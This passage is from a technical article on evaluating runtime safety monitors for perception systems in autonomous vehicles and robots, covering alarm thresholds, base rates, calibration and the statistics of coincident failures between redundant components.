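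Separating the monitor from the detector helps the vehicle only if it lowers the conditional miss rate, which is the share of the detector's failures that the monitor also misses. A fused monitor that catches more of these failures than a separate one leaves fewer silent failures, however much it shares with the detector. The advantage of a separate monitor is that it may be less likely to miss the same things as the detector in untested conditions. An overall COCO score can't measure that advantage because it doesn't show which failures each monitor caught. A weak monitor may still be worth adding if it catches people the stronger one misses.

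### An earlier comparison with image classifiers

An older system, *DECIDER* (Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues, 2024), shows the same trade-off more sharply. It monitors an image classifier by training a second classifier and measuring how far the two disagree. The second classifier takes the first one's early features and passes them through its own layers, which match the image to descriptions of each class's visual traits. The language model GPT-3 generated the descriptions, and CLIP converted them to numbers that can be compared with image features.

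One test used pictures of water birds and land birds in which the background was misleading. Suppose the first classifier sees a land bird in front of a lake and gives "water bird" a probability of 0.9. The second classifier responds to the shape of the beak and feet, and gives it 0.2. DECIDER scores the disagreement by cross-entropy:

−0.9 × ln 0.2 − 0.1 × ln 0.8 = 1.47

If the second classifier had also answered 0.9, the score would have been 0.33. A high score raises the alarm.

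On these birds, DECIDER caught 61% of failures with a false alarm rate of 14%. The best measure of the first classifier's own uncertainty caught 49% with a false alarm rate of 20%. The second classifier was also more accurate than the first, at 82% compared with 75%, so a developer might have used it instead. On clip art, the second classifier was less accurate than the first, at 30% compared with 33%, but DECIDER still caught 84% of failures, compared with 68% for the best alternative.

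Subramanyam and colleagues then replaced the second classifier with CLIP itself, which shared no layers with the first classifier. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when alarms match failures perfectly and 0 when the two are unrelated, fell from 0.46 to about 0. They explain that CLIP's features differ so much from the classifier's that disagreement no longer indicates a failure. CLIP also makes its own mistakes, and each one can set off a false alarm. Kuhn similarly found that in self-driving cars, disagreement with a separately trained steering network barely predicted disengagements.

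Unlike the second classifier, CLIP also had no training on the task, so sharing layers may not explain the whole difference. Another of their tests supports some separation, because the second classifier worked best when it branched off early. With a transformer as the monitored classifier, the coefficient was 0.42 when the branch started after the first layer and 0.30 when it started after the ninth. The researchers suggest that later layers carry more of the first classifier's biases. In these tests, the best monitor shared only a little of the classifier's processing.

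### When the target is novelty

A separate model can be the stronger choice for out-of-distribution detection. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, took features from four foundation models and estimated how common each image's features were in Cityscapes, a set of street scenes mostly from German cities. They compared these estimates with seven methods that use a road-scene network's own internal values or outputs.

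The best foundation model was Grounding DINO, which finds objects described in words. It picked out images with unexpected objects on the road with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for the best of the seven methods. In dense artificial fog the two were almost equal, at 1.00 and 0.98. Part of the advantage came from Grounding DINO's architecture. A version of CLIP with the same type of backbone as the road-scene network still did better than the best of the seven methods on unexpected objects, at 0.90, but worse in fog, at 0.86.

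A novelty detector doesn't need to know what the monitored network did, so it loses nothing by being separate. The loss appears when the same score has to predict mistakes. Keser and colleagues ran the road-scene network on images from India and kept only the ones most like Cityscapes. They measured quality by mean intersection over union, the overlap between the predicted and true areas, averaged over classes:

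| Share of images kept | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
| 100% | 43.6% |
| 75% | 44.7% |
| 50% | 46.9% |
| 25% | 49.4% |

The network did better on images that looked more familiar, so the score contains some information about failures. But discarding the least familiar three quarters of the images improved the result by less than 6 points. An ordinary novelty threshold would be even less practical, because setting it to accept 95% of the Cityscapes images would reject almost every Indian image, including those the network handles well.

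### Vision-language models as monitors

Developers can also prompt a vision-language model to say whether something has gone wrong. This needs no failure labels, and the model shares no features with the detector, but it may miss the same objects as the detector. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues, 2026) tested three models by prompting them to list the road users and traffic lights in 1,000 daytime street images. All three left out objects more often than they listed objects that weren't there. GPT-4.5-preview, the best of them, left out objects 1,591 times, listed nonexistent ones 252 times, and gave a perfect list for only 29% of the images. These models are old, so current ones should do better, but a model that tends to leave objects out is poorly suited to monitoring for missed pedestrians.

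They also had GPT-4o judge a smaller model's lists by checking whether that model's repeated answers agreed. The judge flagged 938 of 1,000 lists as unreliable, so its verdict carried little information. Responses took about six seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 83 metres. Smaller models on faster hardware could shorten the delay, but for now such a monitor is better suited to slow robots or reviewing recordings.

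More information about the monitored system helps these models too. Farooq and colleagues, whose models almost never recognised unsafe frames, also measured how often they recognised potentially unsafe ones. The strongest model recognised 31% when given 32 camera frames and 50% when it also received the robot's motion and lidar readings. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) compares four language models as judges on a related task, checking whether a driving model's written reasoning matches the path it plans. Their F1, a score that combines missed mismatches and false alarms, was between 0.56 and 0.62 when they received the path as raw coordinates, and between 0.65 and 0.82 when they also received the path's position relative to the lanes.

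A model's stated confidence may not help in choosing which warnings to trust. One model that Farooq and colleagues tested was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones when it received only camera images, with a correlation of about −0.5 for the longest sequences. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites overconfidence as a reason not to use such scores directly. Its monitor takes a camera image with the planned path drawn on it, and a calibration step is meant to keep the probability of missing an unsafe path below a limit the user chooses.

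*VeriFuse* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a narrower job. A vehicle and a roadside unit each propose objects, and the model selects a proposal, asks for a correction or rejects it. The model doesn't locate objects itself, which the researchers consider too unreliable and resource-intensive. Because it works only on objects that at least one detector has proposed, it can't recover a pedestrian that both detectors miss.

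Some developers have gone back to using the monitored network's own features. In *Progress Probes $P^2$*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) monitor models that control robots from camera images and instructions. They argue that an external vision-language model adds too much complexity and computation, so they instead train linear models on the controller's activations to estimate how far a task has progressed. Their monitor raises an alarm when this estimate departs from the expected progress. It needs little computation and has direct access to the controller's internal state, but it can't use information that the controller has failed to represent.

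## Setting the alarm threshold and scoring the monitor

Before a vehicle can use a monitor, someone has to choose its alarm threshold. Even a monitor with a high AUROC can raise too many false alarms to be usable, because failures are much rarer on the road than in most test sets.

### A million frames

Suppose a detector fails on 1 frame in 1,000, and its monitor catches 80% of those failures at a false alarm rate of 5%. If the scores for failures and successes follow two bell curves of equal width, this monitor has an AUROC of about 0.96, slightly better than Kuhn's best result for disengagements. Over 1,000,000 frames it produces:

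| | Component wrong | Component right |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 800 | 49,950 |
| No alarm | 200 | 949,050 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |

Only 800 of the 50,750 alarms, about 1.6%, are correct. At 10 frames per second, the million frames last just under 28 hours, and the monitor raises a false alarm every two seconds on average.

The share of alarms that are correct is called precision. If π is the component's failure rate, r the share of failures caught and f the false alarm rate, then:

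precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Unlike AUROC, r and f, precision depends on how common failures are, as *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out about monitors for AI agents. Precision in that paper was 0.97 to 0.99, but only because 87% of the test runs were failures.

For half of the alarms in the example to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.08%, or one false alarm per 1,250 correct frames. Stefan Axelsson described the same problem in 2000 for software that detects network intrusions. According to Erbacher's *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors in that field still had false alarm rates of around 1 in 100, and only rare exceptions reached 1 in 1,000.

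Perception monitors can be much further from this target. The lidar monitor TRIM has a false alarm rate of 50% when set to catch 80% of errors. On its test set, where the detector fails on 15% of frames, about 22% of TRIM's alarms would be correct. If the detector failed on one frame in 1,000, 0.16% of the alarms would be correct.

### Requiring several alarms in a row

Waiting for several alarms in a row before acting reduces false alarms. Process plants do this with delay timers, which Adnan, Izadi and Chen analyse in *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems* (2011), assuming that successive samples are independent. Under that assumption, requiring three alarms in a row cuts the false alarm rate in the example from 0.05 to 0.05³, or 0.000125, and the number of frames with false alarms from 49,950 to about 125. In a long failure, the alarm comes about 0.35 seconds later on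 average, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 5 metres. The rule also misses any failure shorter than three frames.

But successive video frames are nearly the same picture. If a wet patch of road sets off a false alarm, it is usually still in view a tenth of a second later. Suppose that each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another on the next frame. The chance of three in a row is then 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 4%:

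| Rule | False alarm frames if independent | False alarm frames if correlated |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm is enough | 49,950 | 49,950 |
| Three in a row | 125 | 40,500 |

In the correlated case, the false alarms come in bursts of about ten frames. A passenger would notice one burst every 20 seconds without the rule and one every 25 seconds with it.

Missed failures also cluster. The 1,000 failed frames might be 100 failures lasting ten frames each. If the 200 frames without an alarm are scattered among them, nearly every failure sets off an alarm within a few frames. If those 200 frames are consecutive within failures, the monitor may miss 20 failures entirely. The conditional miss rate per frame is 20% in both cases, so developers should also count the failures that never set off an alarm.

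How strongly frames are correlated depends on the cause of the errors. *The missing link* (2021) contrasts rain, where errors in locating a car may be independent from frame to frame, with a reflective car body, which causes the same error every time. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) shows how much assuming independence matters, using a KITTI car that a lidar detector lost for three time steps. A tracker that treats misses as independent would put the probability that the car is still there at 0.11, while one that expects misses to persist would put it at 0.875. The safest way to find the real false alarm rate is to measure it on long continuous recordings. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) measured it in long simulations after finding that the independence assumption gave wrong rates.

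There is also little time to wait for repeated alarms. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracking software drops the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. A rule that waits for ten alarms would use up most of that time. Hospitals can wait longer, but even there the gain is modest. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) cites an intensive care unit where a 14-second delay halved the false alarms.

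A sequential test weighs the evidence from each frame instead of counting alarms. Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans (2026), in *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, built one for software that follows an object through a video. It keeps a running value X, which starts at 1 and changes with every frame:

X → X × (1 + λ(ε − M))

M is the tracking quality on that frame (from 0 to 1), ε is the lowest acceptable quality, and λ sets how strongly the test reacts. With ε = 0.5 and λ = 1, a frame of quality 0.1 multiplies X by 1.4. If the alarm level is 20, nine such frames in a row raise X from 1 to past that level. As long as each frame's expected quality, given all the earlier frames, is at least ε, the chance of X ever reaching 20 during the video is at most 1 in 20. Because the expectation accounts for earlier frames, this holds even when frames are correlated.

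The weak point is M, which has to come from the tracker's own confidence because the object's true position isn't known on the road. The guarantee then covers only drops in confidence, so the alarm won't go off if the tracker follows the wrong object with high confidence.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

If the monitor's score is a reliable probability p that the component is failing, the best rule is to raise an alarm when the expected cost of silence is higher than the expected cost of an alarm:

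p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

*Removable Defects* (2026) traces this rule to work by Chow in 1957 and 1970, and concludes that the threshold is an economic quantity that must change with the stakes. A car might therefore use a lower threshold at higher speed.

Few monitors output reliable probabilities, so developers can instead add up the losses at several thresholds and pick the threshold with the lowest total. This table shows the totals for the monitor in the million-frame example, again assuming bell-shaped scores. One false alarm counts as one unit of loss.

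| False alarm rate | Failures caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct | Total cost if a miss costs 100 | Total cost if a miss costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 273 | 999 | 21% | 74,000 | 1,455,000 |
| 1% | 564 | 9,990 | 5.3% | **54,000** | 882,000 |
| 5% | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% | 70,000 | 450,000 |
| 20% | 950 | 199,800 | 0.5% | 205,000 | **300,000** |

At the 5% setting, the monitor is better than no monitor only if a miss is more than 62 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is more than about 4,700 times as bad, it would be better to raise an alarm on every frame, which means not driving at all. Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of range with ALERT. The comparison should use the average harm over all misses, because most missed frames don't end in a collision, though hitting a pedestrian is far worse than 4,700 brief slowdowns. That average is hard to estimate,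 and the harm from a false alarm depends on whether the fallback is a slight slowdown or an emergency stop.

Many researchers choose the threshold with the largest gap between the share of failures caught and the false alarm rate (the Youden index). This ignores both costs and how rare failures are. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) gives an example from structural inspection in which the Youden threshold was not the cheapest. The cheapest threshold had an expected cost of €1.4 million, compared with €1.9 million for one that earlier authors had recommended.

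### Setting it on separate data

Developers should set the threshold on drives they use for neither training nor testing. A monitor usually separates failures from successes better on its training data than on new data, so a threshold set on the training data will miss more failures than expected. A threshold set on the test data makes the published result look too good. The perception component must not have trained on the threshold-setting drives either, which was a problem with KGFP's threshold.

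Developers can also choose a maximum miss rate and set the threshold to meet it. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) does this for robot and driver warning systems. Suppose the calibration drives contain 99 separate failures and the limit is 10%. The developer sorts the failures by the monitor's score and sets the threshold at the tenth lowest. If the next failure comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 gaps below, between and above the 99 scores. Ten of those gaps lie below the threshold, so the monitor has a 10% chance of missing the failure.

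The method assumes nothing about the distribution of the scores, but it needs examples of failures. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 failures, and with exactly 99 the threshold is the lowest score among them. Near-identical frames of one missed cyclist count as one failure.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the limit to silent failures, which are failures that occur without an alarm. If a robot fails on 4% of its runs and its developers accept silent failures on 0.1% of runs, the monitor may miss at most 2.5% of failures (0.1 / 4). A stricter limit can cause more false alarms, and the method does not guarantee that their rate stays tolerable.

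When failures are too scarce to help set the threshold, developers can set it from successful runs alone, as *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) does for a two-armed robot. This limits the false alarm rate but leaves the miss rate unknown.

### When conditions change

All of these limits assume that the calibration data resemble what the vehicle encounters later. If fog makes the detector fail ten times as often, the best threshold changes even if the monitor works as well as before, because each alarm is now more likely to be correct. Usually the monitor also gets worse. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tested a driving model that explains its decisions in words, and counted an alarm whenever a disturbance to the camera image changed the explanation. This rule caught 76.5% of unsafe plans in light fog, with a false alarm rate of 3.7%, but only 60.0% in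 heavy fog, with a false alarm rate of 10.2%. Changing the threshold can't improve both rates at once. The test also compared each foggy image with a clear copy, which a car on the road doesn't have.

Another option is to keep adjusting the threshold after deployment. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested this on simulated robot arms, with a target false alarm rate of 10%. With a fixed threshold, the rate was between 8% and 23%, depending on the set of tasks. With an updated threshold, it stayed between 8% and 9%, except when several conditions changed at once and failures became common. In those cases it reached 19% to 37%.

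The threshold has to be updated only after successful runs. When the researchers updated it after every run, the monitor came to treat failures as normal, and the share of failing runs it flagged fell from 94% to 29%. A robot arm can often detect whether it completed its task, but a car may never get a signal that it missed a pedestrian. Updating the threshold on a car could therefore slowly raise it for scenes where the detector's failures go unnoticed.

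### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Error rates treat all failures as equally dangerous. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that can take the consequences into account:

- **Safety gain** is the amount of hazard that the monitor removes, found by comparing the system with and without it.
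- **Residual hazard** is the amount that remains, compared with a system whose perception is perfect.
- **Availability cost** is how much of its mission the system loses because of the monitor.

The simplest version counts each failed frame as one unit of hazard and each false alarm as one unit of lost availability, then divides each total by the number of frames. The 10,000-frame test drive from the start had 400 failures, of which the monitor caught 300, and 480 false alarms. The safety gain is 300/10,000 = 0.03, the residual hazard is 100/10,000 = 0.01, and the availability cost is 480/10,000 = 0.048. The safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard without a monitor, which here is 0.04.

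Now suppose that only 40 of the 400 failures involve someone in the car's path, and the monitor catches 20 of those. If only these failures count as hazards, the safety gain and the residual hazard are both 0.002, so the monitor removes only half of the hazard even though it catches 75% of all failures.

These measures are easy to misread on their own, because a monitor that raises alarms at random also has a positive safety gain. Guerin and colleagues compared two monitors for a small image classifier on ordinary and brightness-altered pictures. One used the classifier's own features and the other used a separately trained network. Dividing their results by the shares of wrong and right answers gives the usual rates:

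| Monitor's features come from | Safety gain | Availability cost | Failures caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier | 0.074 | 0.154 | 23% | 23% |
| A separate network | 0.184 | 0.304 | 57% | 45% |

The first monitor did no better than chance, since it rejected right and wrong answers equally often. The separate network's safety gain was more than twice as high, but much of that came from raising more alarms.

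The choice of what to count can also reverse the conclusion of an evaluation. In a simulated pedestrian test, another monitor had an availability cost of 0.065 when the researchers counted false alarms per frame, and 0.800 when they counted the time the car stood still.

### Three kinds of monitor on a landing approach

Dario and colleagues used these measures to test their three-way scheme on aircraft landing. The monitored component was a small YOLOv5 detector that finds the runway in a camera image. An image counted as a failure if the detector missed the runway, placed its box too loosely or reported a runway that wasn't there. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which had appeared in training, and the detector failed on 20.2% of them. None of the three monitors learned from failure labels:

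- The operating-domain monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the limits for a normal approach.
- The unfamiliar-input monitor checks whether the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied its pixels are) and amount of edges are within the range of the training images.
- The model-behaviour monitor checks whether the values in the detector's last layer are within the ranges that went with correct detections in training.

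The last two columns convert the published figures into rates.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Failures caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar input | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Model behaviour | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| Domain and input | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% | 34% |
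| Domain and behaviour | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 25% |
| Input and behaviour | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 35% | 25% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

Only the model-behaviour monitor was clearly better than chance. The first two monitors had similar safety gains to it, but they rejected good images almost as often as bad ones.

The figures don't establish that the monitors complement each other, although Dario and colleagues take the nearly additive gains as evidence that they do. Three monitors that independently caught 23%, 20% and 20% of failures would together catch about 51%, even if their alarms were random. With all three running, the system rejected 41% of the images, and the detector had failed on 24% of those, hardly more than the 20% in the whole test set. The researchers consider this loss of availability too high for a safety-critical system.

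They then added five kinds of corruption to the images, each at three strengths, and tested the two monitors that depend on the image. These are some of the results, again converted into rates:

| Corruption | Detector fails on | Unfamiliar input: caught / false alarms | Model behaviour: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24% | 37% / 41% | 21% / 10% |
| Dense fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
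| Weak noise | 32% | 100% / 100% | 12% / 17% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The unfamiliar-input monitor caught nearly every failure in dense fog and in noise by rejecting nearly every image. This is sensible in strong noise, where the detector is usually wrong, but in dense fog the monitor rejected 94% of the detector's correct answers. Dario and colleagues accept this because such conditions are rare.

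Under strong noise, the model-behaviour monitor did much worse than chance. It uses the values behind each box that the detector returns, so it probably has nothing to check when the detector returns no box. If noise made the detector miss most runways, the monitor would have raised no alarms on those images and raised them mainly on images where the detector still found the runway.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

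Two monitors are comparable only if they watch the same component and use the same failure labels. Guerin and colleagues warn that a method that works with one model may not work with another, and changing the labels can shift the AUROC by more than most new methods do.

Monitors also have to be compared at the same false alarm rate. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the single-frame version of TRIM caught more errors than the four-frame version (73.5% compared with 66.1%) but also had more false alarms (47% compared with 37%). When Yatbaz and colleagues set both to catch 80% of errors, the four-frame version had slightly fewer false alarms (50.2% compared with 53.5%). The survey by Ferreira and colleagues lists a standard measure, the share of failures caught when the monitor accepts 95% of valid inputs. For a car, 95% is too low, and a limit based on tolerable false alarms per hour would be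 more useful.

AUROC alone can't replace such a comparison. In the version of TRIM that reads all three sets of activations, going from one frame to four raised the AUROC from 0.679 to 0.692, but the false alarm rate when catching 95% of errors stayed at 83%. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) averages its results over ten thresholds so that no method benefits from a lucky choice. This is fairer than picking one threshold after seeing the results, but a deployed robot has to use a single threshold.

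Every comparison should include the component's own confidence score, since the component already produces it. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that no common method for image classifiers beat plain softmax confidence across a realistic range of failures. A random monitor is also worth including. Ferreira, Arlat and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on 79 datasets and found them no more accurate than random alarms. Both results concern older classifiers, but the landing figures suggest that these baselines are still needed.

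Confidence can be too weak a baseline for object detectors. In the TRIM study, it flagged 98% of the errors but also 99% of the correct frames. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because frames with errors tend to contain more objects, so they are more likely to include one detected with high confidence. A count of the detector's boxes may be a harder baseline to beat. On KITTI, it did about as well as the detector's activations.

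## Calculating the effect of shared failures

The failure rates of a detector and its backup can be multiplied to find how often both fail together only if their failures are independent. If each fails on 1 frame in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both will fail on about 1 frame in a million. Independence means something different for a monitor than for a second detector.

### Two meanings of independence

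Two events are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. Engineers who use a second detector as a cross-check want the two detectors' errors to be independent, and the error correlation measures how far the errors are from independence.

A monitor's alarms, by contrast, must depend on the component's errors. In the 10,000-frame test drive used earlier, the monitor raised 780 alarms and caught 300 of the detector's 400 failures. If its alarms had been independent of the errors, it would have caught 7.8% of the failures, or about 31.

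The causes of the component's failures should be unrelated to the causes of the monitor's misses. Fog that hides a pedestrian from the detector does little harm if the monitor reliably raises an alarm in fog. But if fog also makes the monitor more likely to miss the detector's failures, its misses are concentrated on the frames where an alarm is most needed.

Error correlation is a poor measure of this because it counts a monitor's false alarms as well as its misses. On the test drive, the monitor had 100 misses and 480 false alarms, and the correlation between its errors and the detector's was 0.17. If its developers removed every false alarm without changing the misses, the monitor would be strictly better, but the correlation would rise to 0.49 because all of its remaining errors would fall on frames where the detector had failed. The conditional miss rate is more useful for evaluating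 a monitor.

### The joint-failure formula

For two detectors, let A be 1 on frames where the first is wrong and 0 elsewhere, and define B the same way for the second. The averages of A and B are the failure rates p₁ and p₂. The product AB is 1 only when both are wrong, so its average is the probability that both fail.

The covariance of A and B is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or P(both fail) − p₁p₂. The Pearson correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which for a yes-or-no variable are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging gives:

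P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When both rates equal a small number p, this is approximately ρp + p², the form used by Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*. The p² term is what independence predicts, and ρp is the extra. Because p is much larger than p², even a weak correlation can dominate the total. For two detectors that each fail on 1 frame in 1,000:

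| Error correlation ρ | Joint failures per million frames | Share of one detector's failures that the other repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 11 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 101 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 501 | 50% |

A correlation of 0.01, which most fields would consider negligible, makes joint failures eleven times as common here as they would be under independence. The backup is still valuable because it removes almost 99% of the failures, but it is wrong to claim that it removes 99.9%.

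The better both detectors are, the smaller the correlation between their failures must be before multiplying their failure rates gives roughly the right joint failure rate. If each detector failed on only 1 frame in 10,000 and the correlation stayed at 0.01, joint failures would be about 100 times as common as independence predicts.

### Why separate development is not enough

Software engineers ran into this problem long before neural networks did most perception. In N-version programming, several teams write separate versions of a program from the same specification without talking to each other, and the system takes a vote among the versions' outputs. Advocates hoped that keeping the teams apart would make the versions fail independently.

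Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this does not follow. Their model treats each program as a random draw from all the programs that such teams might write. The difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that such a program fails on input x. If two teams work separately, their programs fail independently on any single input x, so the probability that both fail on it is θ(x)².

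A deployed system meets many different inputs, however. Averaging over them gives:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E is the average over inputs, and Var is the variance, which measures how much θ differs from input to input. The term (E[θ])² is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. Variance can't be negative, so on average two separately developed programs fail together at least that often. The actual probability equals this one only if every input is equally hard.

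Suppose that 90% of a detector's inputs are easy and make it fail 0.1% of the time, while 10% are hard and make it fail 10% of the time. The average failure rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109, or about 1.1%. For two detectors from the same process:

- Independence predicts a joint failure rate of 0.0109² = 0.000119.
- The actual rate is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001001, which is 8.4 times as high.

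The detectors in this example exchange no information, but about 92% of each one's failures happen on hard inputs, so a failure of one is strong evidence that the input is hard. When one fails, the other's chance of failing rises from 1.1% to 9.2%, even though the correlation between their errors is only 0.08.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the same effect with two coins. Under one condition each lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If both conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but they land tails together 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected if they were independent.

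In a larger example, they assumed an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000 per program and a target of 1 in a billion for the voting system. Five programs would meet the target if failures were independent, but seventeen were needed with the variation in difficulty that they considered reasonable. Adding programs can make the vote worse on inputs where most teams' programs fail, because a larger group is then more likely to have a wrong majority.

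The model applies to neural networks if the development process includes the training data, the architecture and the random starting weights. θ(x) is then the share of networks trained this way that would fail on x. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) considered θ(x) practically impossible to estimate, because doing so would require many independently written programs. Training twenty copies of a small network is much cheaper than hiring twenty programming teams, so a perception developer could at least roughly identify which frames most copies get wrong.

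The formula gives averages over all the pairs a process could produce. A particular pair can do better or worse, and Eckhardt and Lee point out that two given programs may fail on entirely different inputs. The model therefore gives a reason not to assume independence, but it can't replace measurements of the two networks that will run in the vehicle.

### Methods with different hard inputs

Developers can also make the two processes different on purpose. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gave each development method its own difficulty function. With methods A and B, the formula becomes:

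P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Joint failures are then rarer than they would be if the methods failed independently.

The detectors from the last example show how much depends on the overlap. Each still finds 10% of inputs hard and fails on 1.1% of all inputs, but the hard inputs are no longer necessarily the same ones:

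| Inputs that are hard for both | Joint failures per million | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (complete overlap) | 1,001 | 8.4 times |
| 5% | 511 | 4.3 times |
| 1% | 119 | The same |
| None | 21 | 0.18 times |

A camera that performs poorly in the dark and a lidar that performs poorly in heavy rain might come close to the lower rows. But Littlewood and colleagues doubt that negative covariance is of much practical use, because nobody could currently justify assuming it for a real system. They say the same about systems whose channels use different sensors. Different sensors are less likely to break down at the same moment, but the people or programs that interpret their readings may still be prone to errors in the same situations.

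They also show that being different is not enough reason to choose a method. Suppose detector A could be paired with either a second copy of itself or a detector B that fails on 15% of A's hard inputs and 30% of A's easy ones. The difficulty functions of A and B have a negative covariance, which lowers the rate of joint failure, but B is wrong so often that the two still fail together on 0.18% of inputs, compared with 0.10% for two separately trained copies of A. Similarly, Zimmermann and colleagues' classifier that used only DINO features was more separate than their fused monitor but much weaker.

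### The same calculation for a monitor

A monitor trained on failure labels does not quite fit these models, which assume that neither team learns anything from the other's mistakes. The formula still works with a small change. Let c(x) be the probability that the component fails on input x, and let m(x) be the probability that the monitor stays silent if it does. Then:

P(silent failure) = E[c] × E[m] + Cov(c, m)

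Dividing by the component's failure rate E[c] gives the conditional miss rate:

conditional miss rate = E[m] + Cov(c, m) / E[c]

E[m] is the miss rate that the monitor would have if failures were spread evenly over all inputs, as artificially inserted failures might be. The covariance term corrects for where the failures really occur. For the detector with 90% easy and 10% hard inputs, three monitors might compare like this:

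| Monitor | Misses on easy inputs | Misses on hard inputs | Average over all inputs | Conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good everywhere | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Weak on the detector's hard inputs | 10% | 60% | 15% | 56% |
| Strong on the detector's hard inputs | 60% | 10% | 55% | 14% |

The monitor with the lowest average miss rate misses more than half of the real failures, and the one with the highest average miss rate misses the fewest. A test that inserts failures at random would therefore rank the monitors in the wrong order.

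Training on failure labels tends to lower the covariance, because most of the labels come from conditions in which the component often fails, so the monitor gets the most training on those conditions. Common causes raise it. If neither network's training data included an overturned lorry, the component is likely to miss one and the monitor has no basis for flagging the error. Which effect is larger depends on the particular monitor, so a low covariance has to be measured too. Littlewood and colleagues raised the same question in 2001 about conventional code that checks a program's behaviour while it runs. They considered the main question about its effectiveness to be how likely it is to fail at the same moment as the program.

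### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of independence in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a Pascal program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment.

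Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million further random cases and compared each of its 241 results per case with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, at least two would have failed together on about 127 cases. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

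The pairs differed greatly in how close their shared failures came to the number expected if the programs failed independently. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 cases, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them, where 0.3 shared failures would be expected. Programs 6 and 22 shared 15 failures, where 11 would be expected.

Programs 8 and 20 also show a limitation of the correlation coefficient. Their error correlation is a moderate 0.59, yet program 20 would have been useless as a backup for program 8. The coefficient can't reach 1 when the two failure rates differ, and program 20 failed on 613 other cases. As a backup for program 20, program 8 would have been right on 65% of program 20's failures. A developer should therefore also report the share of the main component's failures that the backup repeats.

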